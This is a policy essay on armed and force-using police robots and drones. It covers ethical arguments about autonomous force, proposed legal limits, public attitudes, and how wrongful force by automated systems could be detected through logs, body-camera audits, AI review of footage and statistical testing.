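The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro notes in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016) that violence is not usually acceptable for people or robots, but that the state authorizes police to use it in certain circumstances to keep the peace and protect people from an immediate threat. A police robot would need some of this authority, which people normally give to officers who swear an oath, can refuse an order and can go to prison. Remote control leaves the authority with such a person, but autonomy does so only if someone who deploys the machine accepts responsibility for everything it does.

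In the companion paper *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, Asaro considers whether robots could meet the requirements for police force or whether, as some have argued, lawmakers would have to revise the law to suit robots. He also considers how automation might affect racial discrimination, given that many people believe technology is neutral. The tests of AI models give some reason for concern, since one model described a nonexistent gun in pictures of Black people. Lowering the legal standard to accommodate machines would be the worse outcome, because the people they misjudged would also lose their legal remedy.

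Heyns organized the debate around two questions about war that apply equally well to police. The first is whether machines can choose targets properly. He imagines experts comparing the results of human and machine decisions without knowing which was which, and says a machine that consistently matched or beat people would pass, even if it made some mistakes. The second is whether machines that pass should hold the power of life and death. Heyns thinks they should not, because giving them that power would violate the rights to life and dignity.

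Human Rights Watch argues from dignity that a machine cannot understand the value of a life and reduces people to data points before killing them. Sharkey (2018) notes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that other scholars have criticized relying on dignity in this debate.

Suppose that in 1,000 similar confrontations officers would wrongly kill ten people and an autonomous system would wrongly kill four. Heyns's position seems to accept six more deaths for the sake of dignity, which would be hard to justify to the families of those six people. He could answer that police should give officers the machine's information, which would save some of the six and keep a person responsible. Whether that works depends on how well people use a machine's advice, and the research on automation bias is not encouraging.

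The dignity argument is also weaker for the fastest decisions, because an officer who fires a second after seeing a dark object has not weighed the value of anyone's life. It is stronger in a long standoff like the one in Dallas, where a person had hours to decide whether to kill a man.

A more practical worry is that operators may use force too readily from a distance. Isaacs and colleagues quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game, and they warn that an operator may feel detached from a person on a screen. Sharing a decision among several people at a distance could also weaken each one's sense of responsibility. But they acknowledge that operators might make better decisions in a calmer setting, and they call for more study.

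The best police evidence on overuse comes from Tasers. In Chicago, patrol officers who received more Tasers used them more, with no sign that gunfire fell. The ACLU expects overuse to be a greater danger with less-lethal weapons than with lethal ones because police see the stakes as lower. In a 2024 case in Lubbock, Texas, police used one robot for two kinds of force. According to Governing, they used it to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself, and when he fled, the operators drove it on top of him to pin him down. This is only one case, but few department policies would have told the operators whether they could do this.

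### Could a robot de-escalate?

A robot can help officers do some of what de-escalation courses teach. It can watch a person while officers stay behind cover and wait for help or a negotiator. Police in Louisville and Indianapolis used force less after training that emphasized time and distance, but they also made fewer arrests. If cheap robots led police to intervene in a larger number of minor incidents, the added encounters could cancel any reduction in force.

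Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not communicate well enough to defuse a situation, so they could not ensure that lethal force was a last resort. This prediction is plausible for a machine acting alone, but a remote-controlled robot can carry a negotiator's voice. A person in distress may talk more freely to a negotiator who is not standing near him with a gun. He may also refuse to believe that the robot has come only to talk, especially since Micah Johnson, whom Dallas police killed with a bomb on a robot, had heard that the robot was carrying a phone.

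How the robot moves and looks may matter as much as what its speaker plays. Zhu and colleagues describe a study in which people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, perhaps because they noticed it sooner, but trusted a person more when he approached slowly. A robot programmed to copy a calm officer might therefore frighten people. Isaacs and colleagues write that robot dogs carry painful associations in some Black communities because of the history of police dogs and of dogs hunting enslaved people.

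Researchers could test this without weapons. Trained actors could play people in crisis while a negotiator spoke to them in person, by phone or through a robot, in random order. Because actors know they are safe, a trial in real standoffs would have to follow, starting with unarmed robots.

### Human control with strict limits

Some proposals fall between prohibition and general use, keeping people in charge and restricting what robots may do. The Policing Project at New York University's law school published the most developed one. Community Resource Hub's *Police Robots* describes it as a template for regulation and as guidance for vendors and police. The proposal would prohibit lethal and less-lethal force by robots. Robots could touch people only in certain circumstances, such as protecting someone during a search and rescue. A person would have to oversee and answer for a robot's interactions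 even if the robot moved by itself, and regular audits would check whether police followed the rules. The Policing Project also wants regulation to specify permitted uses rather than leave that decision to departments.

Isaacs and colleagues, who worked on these questions at the Policing Project, treat autonomous weapons in policing as a "non-starter". For places that allow remote force anyway, they suggest stricter conditions than officers face:

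- Operators would have strong duties to de-escalate, because they are not in danger.
- Police might use a robot's weapon only to replace lethal force with less-lethal force.
- The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use and certified that it met the guidelines.
- An independent and public review would follow every use.

The lock would work well in a siege but badly in a school shooting, where the drone company aims to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. It would also be a weaker safeguard than it seems if the supervisor saw only the operator's screen, since both could make the same mistake. A second camera angle or a direct line to the original caller would make the supervisor a better check. Dallas would have met this condition, because the chief approved the plan, but not the condition on replacing lethal force.

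The replacement condition follows the best argument Axon's ethics board heard for Taser drones. According to *Project ION*, the board's report on the proposal, Tasers have a short range, so officers facing an armed person often use guns instead. A remote Taser could get close to the person without risking an officer. The board focused on a limited pilot program but rejected the company's proposal in 2022, citing weak oversight of American police.

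Chicago's experience is an imperfect guide to remote Tasers, because its officers still had to come within range themselves. A pilot might show whether remote Tasers replace gunfire, but police gunfire is so rare that one city would probably have too few cases to settle the question.

Stricter rules can also prevent useful actions. The ACLU of Florida recommends that communities prohibit robots from using any force against people, including "pushing, nudging, or pressing them", with an exception for ordinary bomb-disposal robots. This would have prevented the pinning in Lubbock. It might also have prevented the Sacramento deputies from pulling away a knife with a magnet, and the Los Angeles County sheriff's department from using a robot's claw to take a gun from an armed man in 2016. Lawmakers could preserve the most clearly useful cases by allowing robots to remove weapons but not to restrain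 or strike people.

### What people accept

Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics in the UK to rate 13 uses of AI in groups. None of the uses involved force. The groups were open to most of them, including live facial recognition for serious crimes under strict conditions. Four groups rated software that predicts whether a person will reoffend, and all four rejected it. They objected to the idea itself, not just to how police might carry it out.

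The groups in Jorgensen and colleagues' study strongly opposed autonomous decisions. They accepted tools that gave officers another piece of information much more readily than tools that might in effect decide for the officers. Since they felt this way about paperwork and investigations, they would probably object at least as strongly to a machine that fires a weapon. But the researchers recruited mainly through a police program on racial disparities, so the participants do not represent the public or the police.

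Zhu and colleagues cite research in which women were less receptive than men to police robots on patrol. They also describe communities in several American cities that were frustrated by expensive and possibly dangerous police robots they had no part in developing. *No Justice, No Robots* (2023) argues that roboticists should not collaborate with police where there are good grounds for distrust.

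Public acceptance cannot make force lawful, but lawful force also depends on people obeying warnings, and they are less likely to obey a machine they distrust. The British groups were wary even of human oversight when nobody could explain how it would work in practice. They wanted to know whether an officer would really make the decision and could be held accountable for it.

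## How wrongful force by an automated system would be detected

No one can be held accountable for wrongful force that goes unnoticed. Police departments have long looked for wrongful force by officers, and they still miss much of it. Some of the same gaps in detection would hide an automated system's errors, although the system can keep a far fuller record than an officer can.

### Five failures and the traces they leave

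| Failure | Example | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Force on a harmless person | A drone fires a Taser at a man holding a phone | An injury, perhaps a witness, and the phone |
| Force where waiting would have worked | A robot sprays a confused man who was about to drop his knife | A record of force that looks justified |
| Failure to protect | Software misses a gun | A victim if the gunman attacks, and nothing if he doesn't |
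| Unequal error rates | Software mistakes phones for guns more often in dark hands | Nothing in any one case |
| Change after a software update | A new version fires when it is less certain | Nothing, unless the log gives the version |

A Taser shock to the man with the phone is the easiest of these failures to discover, because he knows he did nothing and can show what he was holding. But if officers help him up and leave without recording that he was holding a phone, the log will contain a gun detection, a warning and a shot, as it would after a correct use of force.

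Force that came too early is harder to detect. If the man really had a knife, a reviewer has to judge what he would have done in the next minute. The appeals judges who considered the shooting of Charles Byers, the man with the hatchet, split two to one over a similar question.

Unequal error rates can be detected only by comparing many cases, and only if someone records the race, age or disability of the people involved, including those the software correctly left alone. A software update can change the behavior of every robot in a city on the same day, whereas officers' habits usually change slowly.

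### What force reports miss

Officers report their own force, and supervisors then decide whether it was justified. San Francisco supervisors made 1,921 such decisions between May 2024 and March 2025, according to *San Francisco Police Department* (2025), an audit by the city's police watchdog, the Department of Police Accountability. They judged 1,900 uses of force to be within policy and none outside it, and left 21 pending, as the rules require for shootings and some other serious cases. The watchdog sustained two allegations of unnecessary force from the same set of incidents.

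San Francisco supervisors found fault in two of 1,921 cases, but their forms don't show whether officers almost always used force properly or supervisors overlooked improper force. Supervisors chose their verdict from a dropdown menu and did not have to explain it. They wrote a comment on only 18% of the forms, and some comments just repeated the conclusion. The department accepted two of the watchdog's 14 recommendations in full and seven in part, and rejected five.

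Supervisors also review only the force that officers report. The best evidence on what officers leave out comes from New York, though it concerns street stops, not force. In 2013 a federal court found the NYPD's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional and appointed an independent monitor. For *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (Doherty and Chen, 2025), retired judges reviewed body-camera footage from 2022. Even in encounters that officers had labeled as stops, they filed no stop report for about one in four of the people stopped. According to *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026), the monitor's figures for 2025 came to almost 10,000 unreported stops.

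Force reports in New York have gaps too. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025) found that police did not always track force properly. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to 12. It left "under consideration" a recommendation to check a sample of footage from street encounters for force that officers had not reported. That check would do the most to show how much force goes unreported.

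A robot could automatically log the force it uses, so nobody would have to remember to file a report. The log would not cover what officers do in response to a machine, such as when they drew their guns at Kenwood High School.

### What body cameras have changed

By 2016 nearly half of American police agencies had body-camera programs, according to the R Street Institute (2025). Trials of the cameras' effects have had mixed results. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) reports that randomly assigning cameras among 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, had very small and statistically insignificant effects on force and complaints. Mustafa and Husain cite another randomized trial in which force was about half as likely on shifts with cameras, and a London trial in which teams with cameras drew 33% fewer allegations per officer. They also cite a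 systematic review that found no clear or consistent effect on most behavior.

These trials measured whether cameras change what officers do. Even if cameras don't change how much force officers use, they could help prove that a particular use of force was wrong. Some evidence of this comes from New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against officers. Newsday reported that the board closed 22% of complaints as "unable to determine" in 2024, a record low. The board collected more than 7,500 hours of footage that year, which would take one full-time investigator nearly four years to watch.

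Footage can help detect wrongful force only if the camera was running. The New York comptroller's team looked for recordings of more than 12,000 incidents and found none for 36% of them. That figure probably overstates officers' failures, because the sample included some encounters that they did not have to record. In almost 8,000 other checks, officers had started recording late or stopped early 18% of the time. In Los Angeles, 22% of officers in serious force cases did not switch on their cameras promptly (Los Angeles Times, *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras*, 2021). In Suffolk County on Long Island, officers had broken camera rules in more than half of the internal-affairs cases that an oversight commission reviewed (O'Keeffe, *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers*, 2026).

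Machines could close part of this gap. GAO's *Federal Law Enforcement*, a September 2026 review by Congress's audit agency, suggests that immigration officers' cameras switch on automatically, for example when a car's emergency lights come on. A robot needs its camera on to work, so the remaining question is whether anyone saves the video.

Most body-camera footage goes unwatched. According to Vital City, the New York monitor can review a couple of thousand of the nearly five million videos that officers record each year, or roughly one in 2,500. Most departments discard recordings after 90 days unless an investigation needs them, but people who request one may wait much longer. The NYPD took an average of 133 business days, more than six months, to grant or refuse a request. Umansky and Farooq (2023), in *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras*, found that departments routinely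 refuse to release footage even after officers kill someone.

### Complaints, lawsuits and early warnings

A complaint or lawsuit requires a person who knows that police wronged him and is willing to pursue it. Many people are unwilling, and a court may dismiss a valid claim on immunity grounds. Automation adds another obstacle because the person may not know that software was involved. Taki Allen saw the image that had brought police to him at Kenwood, but a driver stopped after a silent alert may never learn of the alert.

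Many departments also run early-warning systems, which count events such as force reports and complaints for each officer and alert supervisors when an officer's count is unusually high. The idea fits the Philadelphia records, in which some officers had fired at people in more than one incident. But an early-warning system cannot flag an officer whose force nobody reported. It also needs upkeep. The San Francisco watchdog found that the unit running the city's system did not audit force reports as its own policy required. At the end of 2024 the department was still combining its old and new force data, partly so that it could process alerts.

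Looking for officers who differ from their colleagues is a method that works badly when applied to machines, because copies of one program tend to err together and none would stand out. Analysts would have to compare software versions, places or conditions instead. If false gun detections were five times as common after dark, for example, that would be worth an alert even if every robot had the same record.

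### Using AI to review footage

Software could review footage that no person has time to watch. In New York, researchers affiliated with Stanford University trained models on transcripts of encounters that retired judges or the monitor's team had classified. The monitor filed the results in court (Denerstein 2026, *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*). In one test, the models distinguished unreported stops from true low-level encounters with 72.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

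*AI for Research*, the research team's own summary, reports that human reviewers found an undocumented stop in 18.7% of the recordings in the monitor's random sample. Among the 300 recordings that the model ranked highest, the share was 36.3%. Using the ranking, reviewers would have found half of the undocumented stops with a quarter of the work. A 36.3% share is too low to justify accusing an officer, but the ranking is useful for deciding which recordings to watch.

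A targeted search like this finds more cases but cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out recordings that the model ranked low. Auditors therefore also need a random sample. The random samples in New York disagree. The retired judges found a stop in 3% of the encounters that officers had classed as low-level, while the monitor found one in 18.7%. The two groups reviewed different sets of recordings, so the gap may come partly from the selection and partly from how strictly they judged.

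The New York models analyze only words, and an armed robot's words might be a recording that never varies. What civilians say could still help. Civilians pushed back more in unreported stops than in reported ones, and a search for phrases like "it's a phone" might find wrongful force that no report mentions.

Models that analyze video images do worse. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes EgoPolice, a benchmark that draws on 185 hours of public footage from Illinois, California, Texas and Washington, DC. Thirty-three students marked whether officers ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The best of 12 models described a one-minute clip correctly about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. The models the university names, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are far from the latest, and the researchers did not test the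 commercial products police already use.

AI has also helped outsiders check the police. In October 2025, a police raid in Rio de Janeiro left 122 people dead, including five officers. Brazilian officials gave investigators the prosecutors' file, which included 4,400 hours of body-camera video. Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) describes how its researchers used software to synchronize the recordings, map the officers' positions and search for gunshots. Only 23% of officers wore cameras, and none of the footage the researchers reviewed showed a killing. A model trained to detect covered lenses helped them find widespread tampering during arrests, shootouts and house entries. The software at first missed an officer who took off his camera outside a home and left it filming for more than an hour, because the picture still looked normal.

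That last case matters for automated logs because a check for missing or blank video will not catch a complete, clear recording of the wrong thing. The Rio investigation also depended on prosecutors who were willing to hand over their evidence.

It can also be hard to know what the software measures. The Virginia Beach training trial relied on people to code footage, and *Artificial intelligence in police research* repeated the analysis with a commercial program called TrustStat. Both methods showed that training improved how officers communicated, but the human coders found that trained officers repeated commands less often, while TrustStat's scores instead showed more respect, calm and a better tone. Polis Solutions, which makes TrustStat and also sells the training, refused to tell the researchers how the program calculates its scores, citing trade secrets. The scores may be accurate,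 but a department should not rely on them alone to decide whether the company's own course works.

### Reports drafted by AI

Police have also begun using AI to write the reports that reviewers depend on. Programs such as Axon's Draft One turn body-camera audio into a first draft, which the officer edits and signs. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) concludes from several studies that the programs save no time and can introduce errors even when officers review the drafts.

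If the camera was running when the dispatcher spoke, an AI draft based on the audio might help detect wrongful force by preserving the dispatcher's words, which the officers in Taylor's simulator left out of their explanations.

The greater danger is that the officer's report stops being a separate source of evidence. An officer's own account can contradict a recording, which may lead an investigator to the truth. If software drafts the account from the recording and the officer approves it, the two will agree even where both are wrong. The problem would be worse if an armed drone mistakenly logged a gun, because the error could pass from the log to the draft and then to the signed report, and a reviewer might count one mistake as three sources. As a simple precaution, officers could record their own accounts before they see the draft.

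Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, raises a further objection on behalf of the ACLU. A company that sells both report-writing software and other police equipment has an interest in how reports describe that equipment, and could train the software to omit a product or make it look good. Stanley does not accuse any company of doing this. Axon makes both Tasers and the report-writing software Draft One, so its software could draft a report on the failure of its own Taser.

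California's SB 524, passed in October 2025, requires police to disclose when they used AI to write a report and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct (GovBuddy's *SB 524*). The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and identify the footage the draft was based on, according to the California State Senate. Keeping the first draft matters because the software is built in a way that hides which words came from the AI, as EFF points out. With the draft, a defense lawyer can see what the officer changed. If the officer read an error and left it in place, somebody would also have to compare the draft with the recording to find it.

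### How many encounters it takes

Even with perfect records, a dangerous fault could stay hidden simply because wrongful shootings are rare. The 3/n limit on what error-free staged tests can prove also applies to real encounters, and a short calculation gives it. If a system has a true rate p of wrongful shootings per encounter, the chance of seeing none in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

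(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that the rate of wrongful shootings is below 1 in 10,000 encounters, a department needs about 30,000 encounters without one. At 100 encounters a day, that takes about ten months.

The calculation assumes that someone would notice every wrongful shooting. If reviewers catch only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3 / (n × d):

| Share of wrongful shootings that reviewers catch | Clean encounters needed |
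|---|---|
| All | 30,000 |
| Half | 60,000 |
| One in ten | 300,000 |

San Francisco's supervisors found no improper force in 1,900 completed reviews. If they caught every case, the true rate of improper force was probably below about 1 in 630, but if they caught only one case in ten, it could have been as high as 1 in 63.

Comparing two systems takes far more data than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

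n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If officers wrongly shoot someone in 1 of 10,000 encounters and a machine would do so in 1 of 20,000, the formula gives about 470,000 encounters per group. At 100 encounters a day in each group, the comparison would take almost 13 years, during which officers would wrongly shoot about 47 people and the machine about 24. Showing that software wrongly shoots people of one race twice as often as people of another, at these same rates, would also take about 470,000 encounters with each group.

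A software company would release many updates in 13 years. If it released one every three months, each version would handle about 9,000 encounters. Suppose an update tripled the rate of wrongful shootings from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. A department that suspended the system after three wrongful shootings in a quarter would catch the faulty version only about half the time. It would also suspend a version whose rate had not changed in about 6% of quarters.

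Field data alone cannot establish that an armed system is safe before it has hurt people, or quickly show that an update made it worse. Pooling data from many cities would help, but only if they used the same software and defined wrongful force the same way.

### Finding errors before they hurt people

Before the software is allowed to use force, developers can run it alongside officers, using the same video and dispatch information the officers receive. It records when it would have used force, but it controls nothing and nobody sees its decisions at the time. If it would have fired at a man who turned out to be holding a phone, the developers learn of the error without the software having hurt anyone.

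A silent trial, in which officers don't see the software's decisions, can't always show whether those decisions were right. If an officer shoots when the software would have waited, nobody can know how waiting would have ended. If the software would have fired but the officer let the man leave without a search, nobody knows whether he was armed. People may also behave differently in front of a robot than in front of an officer. And if the software correctly identifies a phone just before an officer fires, withholding that information may lead to a preventable death, so a trial should have a rule for when to start sharing it with officers.

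Near misses provide more data than shootings. Suppose the software mistakes a harmless object for a gun in 1 of 100 encounters, and an operator nearly always catches the error. By the formula, about 4,700 encounters per group are enough to detect a halving of that rate, a hundredth of the number needed for wrongful shootings. But the near misses have to resemble the errors that lead to deaths, because a program could stop mistaking umbrellas for guns and still misread a child's toy gun.

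Aviation has a useful model for collecting reports of near misses. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report close calls in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. Similarly, police operators could report to a body outside their department when they had almost approved a shot at the wrong person. Such reports show what kinds of errors occur but not how often, because they are voluntary. Confidentiality is also harder to defend in policing, because a man whom a drone nearly shot has a strong claim to know about it. If the operator had injured him, a promise of leniency could not reasonably apply.

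Staged tests are the best check on updates. Before each release, developers could run the old and new versions on the same several thousand recorded scenes, and people would review only the scenes where the two gave different answers. This would reveal a change in behavior within hours instead of years. It would not reveal a fault that both versions share, and recorded scenes do not change in response to what the software does. An outside group should keep adding scenes that the developers cannot see, so that they cannot tune the software to the test.

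Auditors can estimate how many wrongful uses of force have gone undetected by comparing two separate sources. Suppose complaints reveal 40 cases, a random audit of footage reveals 30, and 12 cases appear in both. The audit found 12 of the 40 cases that complainants reported, or 30%. If it found the same share of all cases, there were about 100, of which 42 are still unknown. The estimate will be too low if the two sources tend to find the same cases, for example because both miss people who were too frightened to complain and whose encounters nobody recorded.

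### Who holds the logs

All of these methods need records. A useful log would contain the original video and sound, the software version and settings, each detection and its score, what the operator saw, every command and its time, and what the object turned out to be. It would also include alerts that nobody acted on, because without those a reviewer would see only the encounters in which force was used.

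Police and companies usually control such material. Mustafa and Husain note that police would hold the footage, the AI's output and the logs, while defendants, witnesses and people who complain would see them only if someone disclosed them. To challenge an AI's description of an event, a person has to know that an AI produced it and needs the relevant footage, the model version and its error rates. The developers of OmniEye, the system built with Rochester police, offer its source code only to verified law-enforcement and public-safety agencies, which would exclude a defense lawyer.

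An independent investigator with the power to demand records can get around this. In November 2026 California's justice department finished reviewing a fatal police shooting from 2023 and made six recommendations to the Mount Shasta police, on subjects including planning, Taser use and communication with dispatchers (Roebuck, 2026, *Calif. DOJ calls for training, policy changes after fatal 2023 Amtrak OIS*). Such an investigation can consider the whole sequence of decisions, as the European court did in *McCann*. But a review that takes three years would come too late for software that changes every few months, and states usually reserve these investigations for deaths. Without random checks of nonfatal cases, a drone that wrongly shocked people but killed no one might never be investigated.

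A department could send an encrypted copy of every log to an outside agency as soon as an encounter ends, so that neither the police nor the manufacturer could later delete or change the log unnoticed. The agency would need staff who could read the logs and legal authority to publish what it found. It would also have to protect video from inside people's homes.
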